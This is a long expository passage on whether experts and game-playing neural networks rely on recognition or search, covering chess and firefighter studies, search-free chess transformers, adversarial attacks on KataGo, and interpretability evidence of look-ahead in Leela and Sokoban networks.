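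The researchers wrote a program that chooses moves roughly as a person might. It counts features of the board, such as pieces lined up with room for more, and multiplies each count by a weight to estimate who is ahead. It then expands the line of play that looks best, drops unpromising branches, and sometimes overlooks a feature. If a move makes three in a row but lets the opponent create two threats at once, a program that scores only the resulting position will choose that move, but searching further would lead it to avoid the move. The researchers adjusted the program's settings to match each participant's choices as closely as possible, and used the length of the best line in its search tree as that person's planning depth.

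Thirty people played in five sessions. Their estimated planning depth rose by about one move, and their strength rose by 90 rating points. The researchers attributed 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer features. The weights did not improve. Among 1,000 users of a phone version, depth, attention and the weights all improved with practice.

Such an estimate depends on the program roughly matching how people think. A player who has learned that a certain shape is dangerous could avoid it without looking ahead, and a program without this feature might overestimate how deeply the player searched. Van Opheusden and colleagues admit that they can't rule out missing features, but the result held under several alternative versions of the program. The program also examined squares similar to those participants looked at. The absolute depth of four to six moves is less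 trustworthy, because the estimate falls if the program is allowed to stop searching once its choice is settled.

When the researchers allowed 20 seconds per move instead of five, people planned further ahead but did not play better, apparently because they also overlooked more features. Looking further ahead helps little if the player misjudges the resulting positions. Stronger players were also better at remembering the features that matter in the game, which probably lets them evaluate positions faster and so look further ahead in the same time. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) describes the game as relatively simple, and van Opheusden and colleagues expect stored knowledge to play a larger part in chess.

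### When the familiar move gets in the way

Recognition can also misdirect a search. Psychologists use the German word *Einstellung*, or "set", for the tendency of a familiar solution to block a better one. Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet studied it in chess in two papers from 2008, *Inflexibility of experts* and *Why good thoughts block better ones*. They gave players a position with two forced wins and asked for the shorter one. The longer win was more familiar because it used the smothered mate, in which a knight checkmates a king trapped by its own pieces.

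Many experts found the smothered mate and missed the quicker win. They were much better at finding the quicker win when a small change to the position made the smothered mate impossible, so it was not too hard for them. With both solutions available, experts performed like players about 600 rating points weaker. The effect was smaller in stronger players and smallest in the very best.

Players who had found the smothered mate said they were looking for something better, but their eye movements showed that they kept looking at the squares involved in the solution they already had. They were searching, but the familiar pattern still determined which moves they considered. More thinking time helps little in such a case unless something brings a new candidate move to mind.

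World champions can also miss very short wins and losses. The Psychologist describes a match against the program Deep Fritz in which Vladimir Kramnik overlooked a mate in one. The white queen gave mate with the support of a knight on f8, a square where knights rarely stand. The unusual pattern may explain the oversight, but a single blunder isn't enough evidence to establish the cause.

Ordinary games are a poor test of how much a master can do without familiar patterns. Most games soon reach a position that nobody has played before, but its pawn chains and castled kings are still familiar. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet came closer to a test in *Specialization Effect and Its Influence on Memory and Problem Solving in Expert Chess Players* (2009), where specialists in different openings solved problems from their own opening and from others. In their own opening, they performed like players about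 200 rating points stronger, and they considered fewer moves but followed each one further than in less familiar positions.

In familiar positions, then, players rely mostly on recognition. The first move that comes to mind is often good enough, and look-ahead mainly catches mistakes. Psychologists describe firefighters' decisions in a similar way. In less familiar positions, players' first ideas are worse, so they have to compare more of them, but they are also worse at searching because they are less sure which moves to try and how to judge the results. The need to compare more moves gives the middle version some support, but it doesn't establish that search is necessary, particularly since some neural networks play strong chess without any tree search. The decline in search ability counts against treating a master's search as the general search of the strong version, since just switching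 from one opening to another makes it somewhat less effective.

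## How firefighters and other field experts decide

Unlike a chess player, who knows exactly what each legal move will do to the board, the officer in charge at a fire often doesn't know where the fire started or whether the floor will hold, and still has to give orders within seconds. In 1985 the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues began asking such officers how they choose. They guessed that time pressure would leave an officer only two options to compare. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) found that most of the time the officers considered only one.

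### Interviews about 32 emergencies

The team interviewed 26 officers, who averaged 23 years of experience, about 32 challenging or non-routine incidents. Each officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then put the events on a timeline and asked what the officer had seen, known and considered at each stage. They counted a decision point wherever the officer could have acted differently. Officers often said they had not been aware of any alternative and did not feel they had made a decision. In those cases, the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have done, or suggested an alternative themselves. The interviewers identified 156 decision points, and the officers had settled 78% of them in less than a minute.

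In 127 of the 156 cases, or 81%, the officer recognised a familiar type of situation and took the action that usually goes with it. In 18 cases the officer consciously compared options, and in 11 the situation was unfamiliar and the officer had to devise a response. Except at one unusually long fire, the comparisons were simple and usually depended on a single consideration, such as safety or time. For example, after a fire had burned away most of a staircase, one commander brought in a ladder rather than send a firefighter up what was left of the stairs, because the ladder was safer.

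### The recognition-primed decision model

The team built a model from these interviews and called it recognition-primed decision making. *Making Decisions in Natural Environments* (Klein, 1997) describes three forms of it.

In the simplest case, a match, the officer recognises the kind of situation, which brings to mind a goal, the signs to watch, an idea of what will happen next and a typical action. At one house fire, the commander sent a crew with a hose into the building. He never considered breaking the back windows and spraying from there, which might have been quicker. When the interviewers raised it, he explained that water from the back would only drive the fire further into the house. He knew the consequence of the alternative, but he didn't report working it out at the time.

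Sometimes the situation is unclear, or something happens that doesn't fit, and the officer has to diagnose it before acting. At a plastics factory, a commander aimed his hoses at the source of the smoke. If the water had been reaching the heart of the fire, the smoke should have turned whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. It didn't, so he concluded the fire was burning deeper inside. When there are several possible explanations, people may build a story around each and keep the most plausible. This is a search over explanations, and people can do it without predicting what an action would lead to.

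An officer can also act without completing a diagnosis. In another burning house, a crew sprayed what looked like the centre of the fire, but the water had little effect. The house was very hot and strangely quiet. The officer did not know why, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, while Klein and colleagues thought he had noticed that the heat, the sound and the effect of the water did not fit together as they usually do. A simple rule, to leave when a fire stops making sense, would have been enough to save the crew.

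In the remaining form of the model, the officer understands the situation but isn't sure the typical action will work. He imagines carrying it out, which Klein calls mental simulation. If he finds a flaw, he tries to repair the plan, and if he can't, he rejects it and turns to the next most typical action. He chooses the first action that seems workable.

### A rescue on an overpass

One commander went through this process in under a minute. A woman had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging, barely conscious, on the metal supports of a sign. Two firefighters had climbed out and were holding her arms and legs. The commander had to find a way to secure her.

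1. He first thought of the standard rescue harness, which fastens from the front. The woman was face down. He imagined turning her over and saw that this would endanger both her and his crew. Fastening the harness from behind instead would have put a severe strain on her back, so he rejected it.
2. The next standard tool was a rescue strap. It also fastens from the front and had the same faults.
3. He tried to think of another way to use the strap, but found none simple enough to talk his crew through.
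4. He then remembered the belt that firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder. It fastens easily from behind with one buckle, and a rope could tie it to the crew above. He found nothing wrong with this and ordered the belt.

The simulation had not accounted for the fit of the belt. Ladder belts are made for sturdy firefighters in thick coats, and the woman was slender. When she began to roll off the support, the crew tried to guide her down by the belt, and she slipped through it. Firefighters on a ladder below caught her. The commander realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. He hadn't thought of it during the rescue because fire crews no longer considered rope a main rescue tool.

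### Why the model cuts both ways

The commander searched over consequences by predicting and judging the result of one action at a time. He never compared two options with each other, but a search doesn't require that. The fireground interviews are evidence against the idea that people decide by listing their options, scoring each one on several criteria and picking the highest total, but they don't show that experts manage without prediction.

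An expert may need to consider only one option. At a car crash, firefighters were shouting for the hydraulic cutters, the standard tool for freeing a trapped driver. The commander noticed that the roof supports had already been severed. He imagined pushing the roof off and lifting the driver out, including how to turn him and support his back. He went through this at least twice before giving the order, and the rescue worked.

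Klein and colleagues don't count how often officers evaluated an option by imagining the action. They call it a common method and say officers often used it in unfamiliar situations. Their coding implies a rough upper limit, because they describe the 127 recognised cases as free of any reported conscious evaluation. If that is right, officers reported simulating an action in at most the other 29 cases, or 19% of the total. Later studies don't settle the question. Klein reports that the model covered between 50% and 95% of the decisions made by tank platoon leaders, design engineers, firefighters and military planners, but these figures combine simple matches with simulations.

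So the officers' own accounts of most of their decisions fit a cached response better than a search. This is a problem for the middle version of the claim only if those decisions were unfamiliar, and most probably weren't. An unfamiliar fire can still call for almost entirely familiar decisions, and the team notes that many of the decisions in these incidents were routine, even though it chose the incidents for their difficulty.

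### A fire outside everyone's experience

One incident was different. In the middle of winter, with a wind chill of −40°F, a tank ruptured at an oil pumping station and the oil caught fire, sending up a wall of flame over 50 feet high. The site had no water and very little foam, and other tanks seemed ready to explode. Fire companies came from six small towns, and none of their chiefs had seen anything like it. The team counted this fire as three of the 32 incidents and kept its figures separate:

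| How the officer chose | Pumping station | All other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar situation | 10 | 117 |
| Compared options | 8 | 10 |
| Devised a new option | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 22 | 134 |

Officers went beyond recognition in 55% of the decisions at the pumping station, compared with 13% elsewhere. The middle version predicts this difference, but other causes are possible. The chiefs had more time, and companies that had never worked together had to agree on a plan. Klein expects people to compare options whenever they are inexperienced, have time, must justify the choice to others or need the best answer rather than an adequate one. Several of these conditions applied at the pumping station.

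The chiefs argued fiercely, made little progress for two days and spent the third just planning. "Our heads were like stone," one of them said. They struggled to judge their options because they didn't know what to expect from any of them. They took a week to contain the fire, and succeeded largely because they brought in consultants who had fought fires of this size, recognised the situation and saw immediately what to do. The chiefs had to rely almost entirely on search because the problem was unfamiliar to them, but search helped them very little without a good model of how such a fire behaves.

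### How far to trust the interviews

These accounts came from memory, and four of the incidents had happened more than five years earlier. People can report only what they were aware of. A commander who spent half a second picturing the result of an order might later remember only the order, so the 81% is the share of decisions for which commanders remembered no evaluation. The share made without any prediction could be lower.

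The percentages also depend on the researchers' judgement. They decided what counted as a decision point, and every routine choice they included raised the share of decisions classed as recognition. They say they worked out the alternatives largely by inference. Colleagues read and criticised each coded interview, but the team never formally measured whether two people coding the same interview would agree. The same researchers then built the model from the same data. Klein and colleagues therefore offer the interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for the model.

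There is less reason to suspect that the interviewers' expectations shaped the result, because it contradicted their prediction. They also began by probing for rules and deliberate comparisons, and asked about other ways of deciding only when they found none. But they studied how officers decide, not whether the decisions were correct, so the interviews can't show that recognition produces good choices.

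### Whether the first idea is a good one

Recognition can replace search only if the first option that comes to mind is good. Klein describes a 1995 test in which 16 skilled chess players thought aloud about four difficult positions. Grandmasters had already analysed the positions and awarded points to 20 of the 124 legal moves. Of the players' 64 first moves, 41 (64%) were among those 20, compared with about 16% for moves picked at random. Random moves are a very low standard, however, since even a weak player can see that most legal moves are bad. More than a third of the first moves earned no points, so look-ahead could still correct many of them.

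*Take The First* (Johnson and Raab, 2003) tested the stronger idea that generating more options can lead to worse decisions. If memory supplies options roughly in order of quality, each further option is likely to be worse than the last, so a longer list gives more chances to choose badly. Handball players generated options for a realistic game situation and then picked one. They chose their first option more than 60% of the time, and strategies that produced fewer options led to better decisions and fewer changes of mind. *When to blink and when to think*, a study of 54 handball players, found that those who preferred to decide intuitively chose faster and better. But the experts were also more intuitive, so greater skill could explain both the preference and the results.

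Two recent chess experiments separate skill from speed more clearly. In both, players had 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to list other candidates and four minutes to calculate before making a final choice. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition* found that the ten strongest of its 34 players, all international masters or grandmasters, chose no better after the four minutes than after 15 seconds. Their first candidate was also better than their second and third. The weaker players improved with the extra time, and they listed their candidates in no particular order of quality.

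In *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 92 players, mostly well below master level. The first moves the players thought of were not reliably better than their later ones, and they kept the first move as their final choice only 37% of the time. On a five-point scale, the average quality of their choices rose from 2.32 under time pressure to 2.93 after calculation. The gain was largest in tactical positions, where the average rose from 2.22 to 3.11. Raab and colleagues still conclude that intuitive choices were no worse than deliberate ones, which is hard to reconcile with these averages. They also conclude that taking the first option becomes reliable only at high levels of skill.

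Both experiments used the same four positions, and ten masters is a small sample. Still, both sets of results indicate that a good first idea requires a great deal of relevant experience. Even an expert may lack that experience on an unfamiliar task, and would then be more like the weaker players, who benefited from working out the consequences of their moves.

### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who spent much of his career showing how confident intuitions go wrong, worked with Klein for several years to find out where they disagreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) report that they agreed on most points. Skilled intuition needs an environment where the signs a person can observe are reliably connected to what happens next, and long practice in that environment with quick, clear feedback.

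Firefighting and nursing both meet the two conditions fairly well. Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, and some of the signs they used had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Predicting share prices or distant political events does not meet the first condition. In a long study by Philip Tetlock, highly educated experts forecast political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Feedback can also mislead. One physician in the early 20th century was often right about which patients would develop typhoid, but his predictions came true because he checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue and spread the disease with his unwashed hands.

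An unfamiliar task fails the practice condition almost by definition. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper where the heat shielding of the structural supports has been unexpectedly damaged. The physics of the building is still regular, but nobody has had the chance to learn its warning signs. Search can help most with this kind of problem, because someone who understands steel and heat could work out what will happen without having seen it before. It can help much less when the environment itself is irregular. Kahneman and Klein attribute the failure of long-range political forecasts to the complexity of history, which would be as much of a problem for careful planning as for intuition.

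In noisy environments, the best available method may be a mechanical rule, which requires neither intuition nor search. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, that compared expert judgement with simple formulas or other such rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, about equally well in 65 and worse in eight. Their advantage comes largely from treating every case the same way. A bank can use a formula to decide on loans without simulating what each borrower will do. But someone has to derive the formula from many similar cases, so it does not help when no similar cases exist.

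Experts therefore need to notice when a problem is new to them. Kahneman and Klein consider this part of genuine expertise, and describe physicians who realise that a patient fits no familiar category and begin a deliberate search for the diagnosis. Recognition determines when this search starts. The search can fail to start because people cannot reliably tell a sound intuition from an unsound one, and confidence is a poor guide. Professionals are especially at risk of skipping the search when a new task resembles one they do well. A financial analyst who is good at judging whether a company will prosper may feel just as sure about whether its shares are cheap, a different and much harder question.

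## Game-playing networks with their search switched off

The middle version of the claim is easier to test on a game program than on a fire officer. Researchers can't stop an officer from picturing the result of an order, but they can switch off a program's tree search and see how well its network plays alone.

### How search trains the network

In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the method, and AlphaZero and the strongest open-source Go and chess networks use much the same one. A single network takes in the board and returns a policy, which gives each move a probability, and a value, which estimates who will win.

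Before every move in training, the program ran a tree search of 1,600 simulations. Each simulation starts from the present position and, at every step, follows the move with the highest score

Q + c × P / (1 + N)

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c controls how readily the search explores. The search soon tries moves that the network favours, but their bonus shrinks with each try, so it keeps choosing them only if they lead to good results. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages along the path.

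Suppose the network gives move A 60%, move B 30% and all other moves 10%. The search discovers a strong reply to A, so A's average falls and most simulations go to B. If A ends up with 240 simulations, B with 1,280 and the rest with 80, the program plays B with a probability of 80%. Training then adjusts the network to give B about 80% straight away, and to predict the player who actually won. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, it minimises

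(z − v)² − Σ π log p, summed over all moves

where z is the result (1 for a win and −1 for a loss), v is the predicted result, π is a move's probability after the search, and p is the probability the network gave it.

This is amortised search, since one forward pass gives roughly the answer that used to take 1,600 simulations. The next search starts from the improved network and finds even better moves, which the network learns to imitate. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) adds that the network learns little from searches that use very little compute, because they mostly return the move it already ranked first. The weak version of the claim holds for any network trained like this.

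AlphaGo Zero's network was slow to learn some things from the search. Human beginners soon learn about ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones across the board and every move is forced. AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training, perhaps because a ladder is easy to follow move by move but hard to judge without doing so.

### What the network can do alone

Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network played the move it rated most probable. Silver and colleagues rated the network alone at 3,055 and the full program at 5,185. A lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, and by the usual formula a player 2,130 points behind would win about one game in 200,000. Yet the network alone was only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that used tree search to beat the European champion in 2015.

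*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of a search-based chess engine's skill a network could learn by imitation. The researchers took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had the engine Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. A transformer with 270 million parameters learned to predict these estimates. To play, it scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest score.

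Ruoss and colleagues compared it with AlphaZero and with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method:

| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | 2418 | 95.9% |
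| Leela, 400 simulations per move | 2858 | 99.6% |
| 270-million-parameter transformer | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, its teacher | 2711 | 99.8% |

The "value only" players still search over consequences one move deep, because they evaluate the position after each legal move and choose the move that leads to the best one. Even this shallow search added 215 points to AlphaZero's policy and 126 to Leela's. The transformer is a closer test of stored skill, because it scores each move without first working out the new position.

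Its rating was 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. They suggest that the ratings differ because people resign lost positions where programs play on, programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and the two groups of players meet too rarely for their ratings to be comparable. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer the word "master" because nobody has tested these networks at slow tournament speeds.

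The transformer also had trouble finishing won games. When several moves score close to 100%, the scores don't distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five, and the transformer keeps no record of the plan it began on the previous move. As a result, it may switch between winning plans until the game is drawn or even lost. To avoid this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the top five moves whenever all five scored above 99%. The player they rated therefore had help from a search engine, but only in positions it was already winning.

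### The strongest search-free chess

Search-free play has improved since then. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained a 191-million-parameter transformer to imitate Leela searches of 600 positions per move. On Ruoss and colleagues' scale, it is rated 2374 with a single forward pass and 2466 when it evaluates the position after each legal move. The single pass takes about 1/56 of the computation the 2024 transformer needs per move. Still, an older Leela network with 400 simulations is rated almost 400 points above the 2466 result.

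Miłosz and colleagues trained Leela's released version of this network by having it play itself, with no search in training or in play, and it gained about 17 points. When they trained it on puzzles alone, it solved more puzzles but lost 258 points, so puzzle scores are a poor guide to how well a network plays.

Puzzles do show how the network copes with longer calculations. Miłosz and colleagues tested the released network on forced mates and counted a puzzle as solved only if every move kept the mate:

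| Length of the forced mate | Solved in single passes |
|---|---|
| 1 move | 99.9% |
| 2 moves | 98.8% |
| 3 moves | 92.6% |
| 4 moves | 77.2% |
| 5 moves | 58.0% |

Longer puzzles offer more chances to go wrong, but that doesn't fully explain the network's lower accuracy on them. After a correct first move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four. If the resulting positions are typical mates in four, the network finds the first move of a mate in five about 75% of the time (58.0 divided by 77.2), compared with 94% for a mate in three. This decline would be expected if a single pass can work out only a few moves, but the network has also had less practice with long mates because they are rarer in games.

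When the network failed a puzzle, the right move was its second choice 71% of the time. A search that compared only the top two candidates would often have included the right move. Chess masters' first ideas have similar room for improvement.

### Planning in training and planning in play

Removing search only at play time doesn't show how much the network owes to search during training. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, separated the two in MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that has to learn its own world model. They used eight tasks, including small-board Go, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Atari games and simulated robots. On their scale, 0% is an untrained policy and 100% is the full system:

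| Where MuZero used tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of look-ahead in training) | 46.7% |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| Only to compute what the policy should imitate | 68.5% |
| For both of these, but not in play | 90.3% |
| In training and in play | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came from using it in training. Search during play added little in most tasks, though it was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging a two-part pendulum upright. Looking only two steps ahead during training was enough to learn a reasonable policy in Go and Sokoban.

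These tasks were all familiar, so Hamrick and colleagues also trained programs on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a small version of Pac-Man and tested them on mazes of a different kind. Search with the learned world model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, but beyond that scores dropped sharply as errors in the model accumulated. If search is what lets a system handle new problems, it should have helped a great deal here.

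Replacing the learned model with the game's real simulator helped somewhat more, especially for programs that had trained on few mazes. But their scores levelled off far below what training on the new mazes would have achieved. The simulator's predictions were accurate, so the remaining fault lay in the learned policy and value function, which the search used to choose which actions to explore and to evaluate the results. In another test, a search that tried every action in turn, again with the real simulator, did much worse than the policy with no search. The value function was unreliable for situations that the policy normally avoids, and it gave some bad ones high values.

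These results don't settle whether unfamiliar tasks require search, but they show that search can help little when its evaluations come from familiar tasks.

### Exchanging training for search

How much search can extra training replace? Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this in Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect their own pair of opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes by AlphaZero's method and let them play with searches of between 1 and 512 positions. On a nine-by-nine board, ten times as much computation in training replaced about 15 times as much computation in play. Suppose a program needs 450 units of computation per move to reach a certain standard:

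| Training computation | Computation per move for the same standard |
|---|---|
| 1 million units | 450 units |
| 10 million units | 30 units |
| 100 million units | 2 units |

The exchange stops when the search has shrunk to a single position, which is the network alone.

The second row uses 9 million more units of computation in training than the first but 420 fewer on every move, so its total is lower only after about 21,400 moves. For one difficult move, searching takes far less computation than extra training. Jones explains that search only has to improve the choice in one position, while training has to improve choices across all the positions the program might meet.

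This gives an efficiency argument for using search on a problem that will come up only once, even if enough training could have prepared a network for it. But the trade-off between training and search applies to positions from the same game and board size that the network practised on. Nobody can train a network in advance for a problem without some idea of what it will be like.

### Rings of stones

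Go offers a harsher test of how programs handle unfamiliar positions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program purely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The training used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own. The resulting program loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by leading it into a kind of position that KataGo misjudges.

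In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker first builds a group near the middle of the board. KataGo surrounds this group with stones that join into a ring, and the attacker then closes in on the ring from outside. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

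| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each. When it searches 4,096 positions per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

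More search helps only partly, because the same network guides it. The search stops at positions where the ring is still on the board, and the network rates those as safe, so every line of play looks fine until one reaches the capture. By then it may be too late to save the ring. Reaching the capture earlier requires searching many more positions. With ten plausible moves at each turn, going from 4,096 positions to 10 million adds only about three and a half moves of depth. The network may also give the saving move such a low probability that the search hardly examines it.

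In December 2022, KataGo's developer changed its training so that 0.08% of practice games started from positions of this kind. The original attack then almost completely stopped working. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against an updated KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested stronger defences and found new attacks that beat all of them. An attack with a larger ring won 56% of games against KataGo's May 2024 network, which had been trained against earlier attacks and was searching 65,536 positions per move. After a KataGo network went through nine rounds of attack and defence, the last attacker still won 42% of games at the same amount of search. The team also built a transformer-based Go program, which lost 78% of its games, so the weakness doesn't come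 from the older network design.

Search does defeat some attacks. According to *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, one attack on the network from the nine rounds of adversarial training won 81% of games when the network searched 512 positions per move, but 4% when the network searched 4,096.

People find the rings much easier. Tseng and colleagues report that the variations look only subtly different to humans and are about equally easy to defend against, and that a novice can learn the defence from a simple explanation. Counting the empty points next to a group works the same way for a ring of any size. KataGo seems to have learned a narrower method that works on the groups that usually appear when it plays itself.

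### Whether the chess positions were new

The middle version could still be true even though chess networks play strongly without external search, for either of two reasons. The networks might be searching internally, and researchers have found signs of look-ahead inside one of Leela's networks. Or the positions might not be unfamiliar enough to require search.

Memory of exact positions can't explain the results, because only 1.33% of the starting positions in Ruoss and colleagues' puzzles were also in the training data. But the transformer had learned from about 530 million other positions with the same pieces, the same goal and many of the same patterns. If a problem counts as unfamiliar whenever its exact position is new, these networks are strong evidence against the middle version, unless they search internally. But ordinary chess games hardly test the claim if an unfamiliar problem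 has to differ in kind from everything in training.

The second definition is reasonable, but a defender of the middle version could misuse it by calling any position familiar if a network handles it and unfamiliar if it doesn't. The Go attacks partly share this problem, because the researchers found the rings by looking for positions where KataGo fails. But KataGo's developer could change how often rings appeared in training without changing the rules of Go. The network then learned to handle the rings it had trained on but kept losing to new variations that people find no harder. Lack of practice therefore explains the failures better than difficulty does. In a fair test of the middle version, researchers would use the training data to decide which positions count as unfamiliar before seeing how well the network plays them.

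## Planning found inside trained networks

A network that plays strong chess without a tree search could still be looking ahead in its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Researchers can check by training a probe on the activations from thousands of positions to predict a fact such as the player's move after next. If the probe does much better than it would on an untrained copy of the network, the trained network probably computes that fact, but it may not use the fact to choose its move. Researchers test this with a causal intervention, in which they change some activations partway through a forward pass and see whether the output changes as predicted. They can set the activations to zero, push them in a chosen direction (steering), or replace them with activations from a slightly different position (patching).

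### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a 15-layer Leela network. It has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores at each one. The team started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved but a weaker Leela network did not.

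In one of these puzzles, White's only winning move is to sacrifice a knight on g6. Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network finds the sacrifice by looking ahead, its activations should contain information about the rook move, and h4 is a natural place to look for it.

For the patching test, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that altered the strong network's choice but hardly affected the weak one. They then copied activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. In layer 10, copying the activations at the square of the player's second move (h4 in the example) lowered the odds of the correct first move by an amount equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. The most sensitive square in each puzzle, excluding that one, the changed square and the square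 of the first move, had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

They also traced how information moves between squares through transformer components called attention heads. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the square of the second move to the square of the first. Cutting that connection, one of about 1.5 million, was enough in more than 10% of puzzles to lower a 50% chance of the correct move to 18% or less. Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece, such as a rook or knight. When the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the second move's square, the network could no longer use the consequences of that move. In 60% of the puzzles tested, this lowered the chance of the correct first move by at least as much.

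A probe identified the player's second move with 92% accuracy. A similar probe on an untrained copy of the network found the right square only 15% of the time.

Together these results are good evidence that the network looks ahead along the winning line, at least in difficult tactical positions. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares that line with others, so they did not establish that it searches. They also found no special role for the square of the opponent's reply, which is odd if the network works through the moves in order. Cruz (2025) later used probes in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found that the network encodes the opponent's moves, even where patching gave no conclusive evidence that it uses them.

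### Solutions that the network finds and does not play

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined the same network one layer at a time. They fed each layer's activations straight into the part of the network that picks the move, to see what the network would play if it stopped at that layer. In 8,648 puzzles, some middle layer ranked the right move first but the network's final choice was different. In the same puzzles, the network gave every later winning move a probability above 50% once the earlier ones had been played. About 87% of these puzzles involve a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

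The look-ahead still worked in puzzles that the network failed to solve. All the tests that Jenner and colleagues had used gave similar results, though some effects were smaller. A probe identified the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In one mate-in-two puzzle, the network gave the right move a probability of only 5.8%. Cutting the connection in layer 12 lowered this to 1.0%, so the look-ahead supported the right move, but something else outweighed it.

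Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play, a preference that grows stronger in the later layers. They steered the activations in layer 13 to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same change solved 519 that it had failed before and failed 129 that it had solved before.

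This is strong evidence that caution keeps the network from playing winning moves, but weaker evidence that steering let it play solutions its look-ahead had already found. The right move in a puzzle is so often a sacrifice that a network that sacrificed more often would do better whether or not it had already found the solution. In the separate set, the steered network also solved 34% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before.

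Leela's network learns to imitate a tree search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the 8,648 puzzles, an average of 93% of its visits went to the right move, so the training target isn't the source of the fault. Training would have corrected the network if it had included such positions, but it probably never did.

So a network can run a look-ahead algorithm correctly and still not act on the result. An observer therefore can't reliably tell from its moves whether it looked ahead, or predict its moves from the look-ahead alone. Similarly, Adams's heavily trained rats kept pressing a lever for pellets that they had learned to avoid. For the middle version of the claim, this means that a failure on an unfamiliar problem may not be due to a lack of search.

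### A box-pushing network that gains from waiting

Leela's network learned from the results of a tree search, so perhaps it's no surprise that the network looks ahead. A network trained to play the puzzle game Sokoban is a better test, because it learned only from rewards. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a box in a corner is stuck, and one careless push can make the level unsolvable.

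In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network without giving it a world model or a planning program. The network has three layers with a memory shaped like the board, and it runs through them three times before each move. After a billion training moves, it solved 99% of new levels. It was trained on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. When the researchers made it wait before its first move, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels.

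Guez and colleagues took these abilities as signs of planning. A table of stored responses would not do better with more time on the same picture, but any calculation that takes many steps could, even one that compares no alternatives. Finding out whether the network was planning therefore required examining its internal computations.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network of the same design and probed it for the direction it would push each box. The probe predicted at least 90% of pushes correctly 50 moves before they happened. When the researchers altered the activations to indicate a different direction, the push changed to match in 49% of cases. The rate was 82% when they counted a case as a success if at least one of the other directions worked without trapping the box. A probe for the direction the player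 would walk was also fairly accurate, but altering those activations changed the player's steps only 7% of the time.

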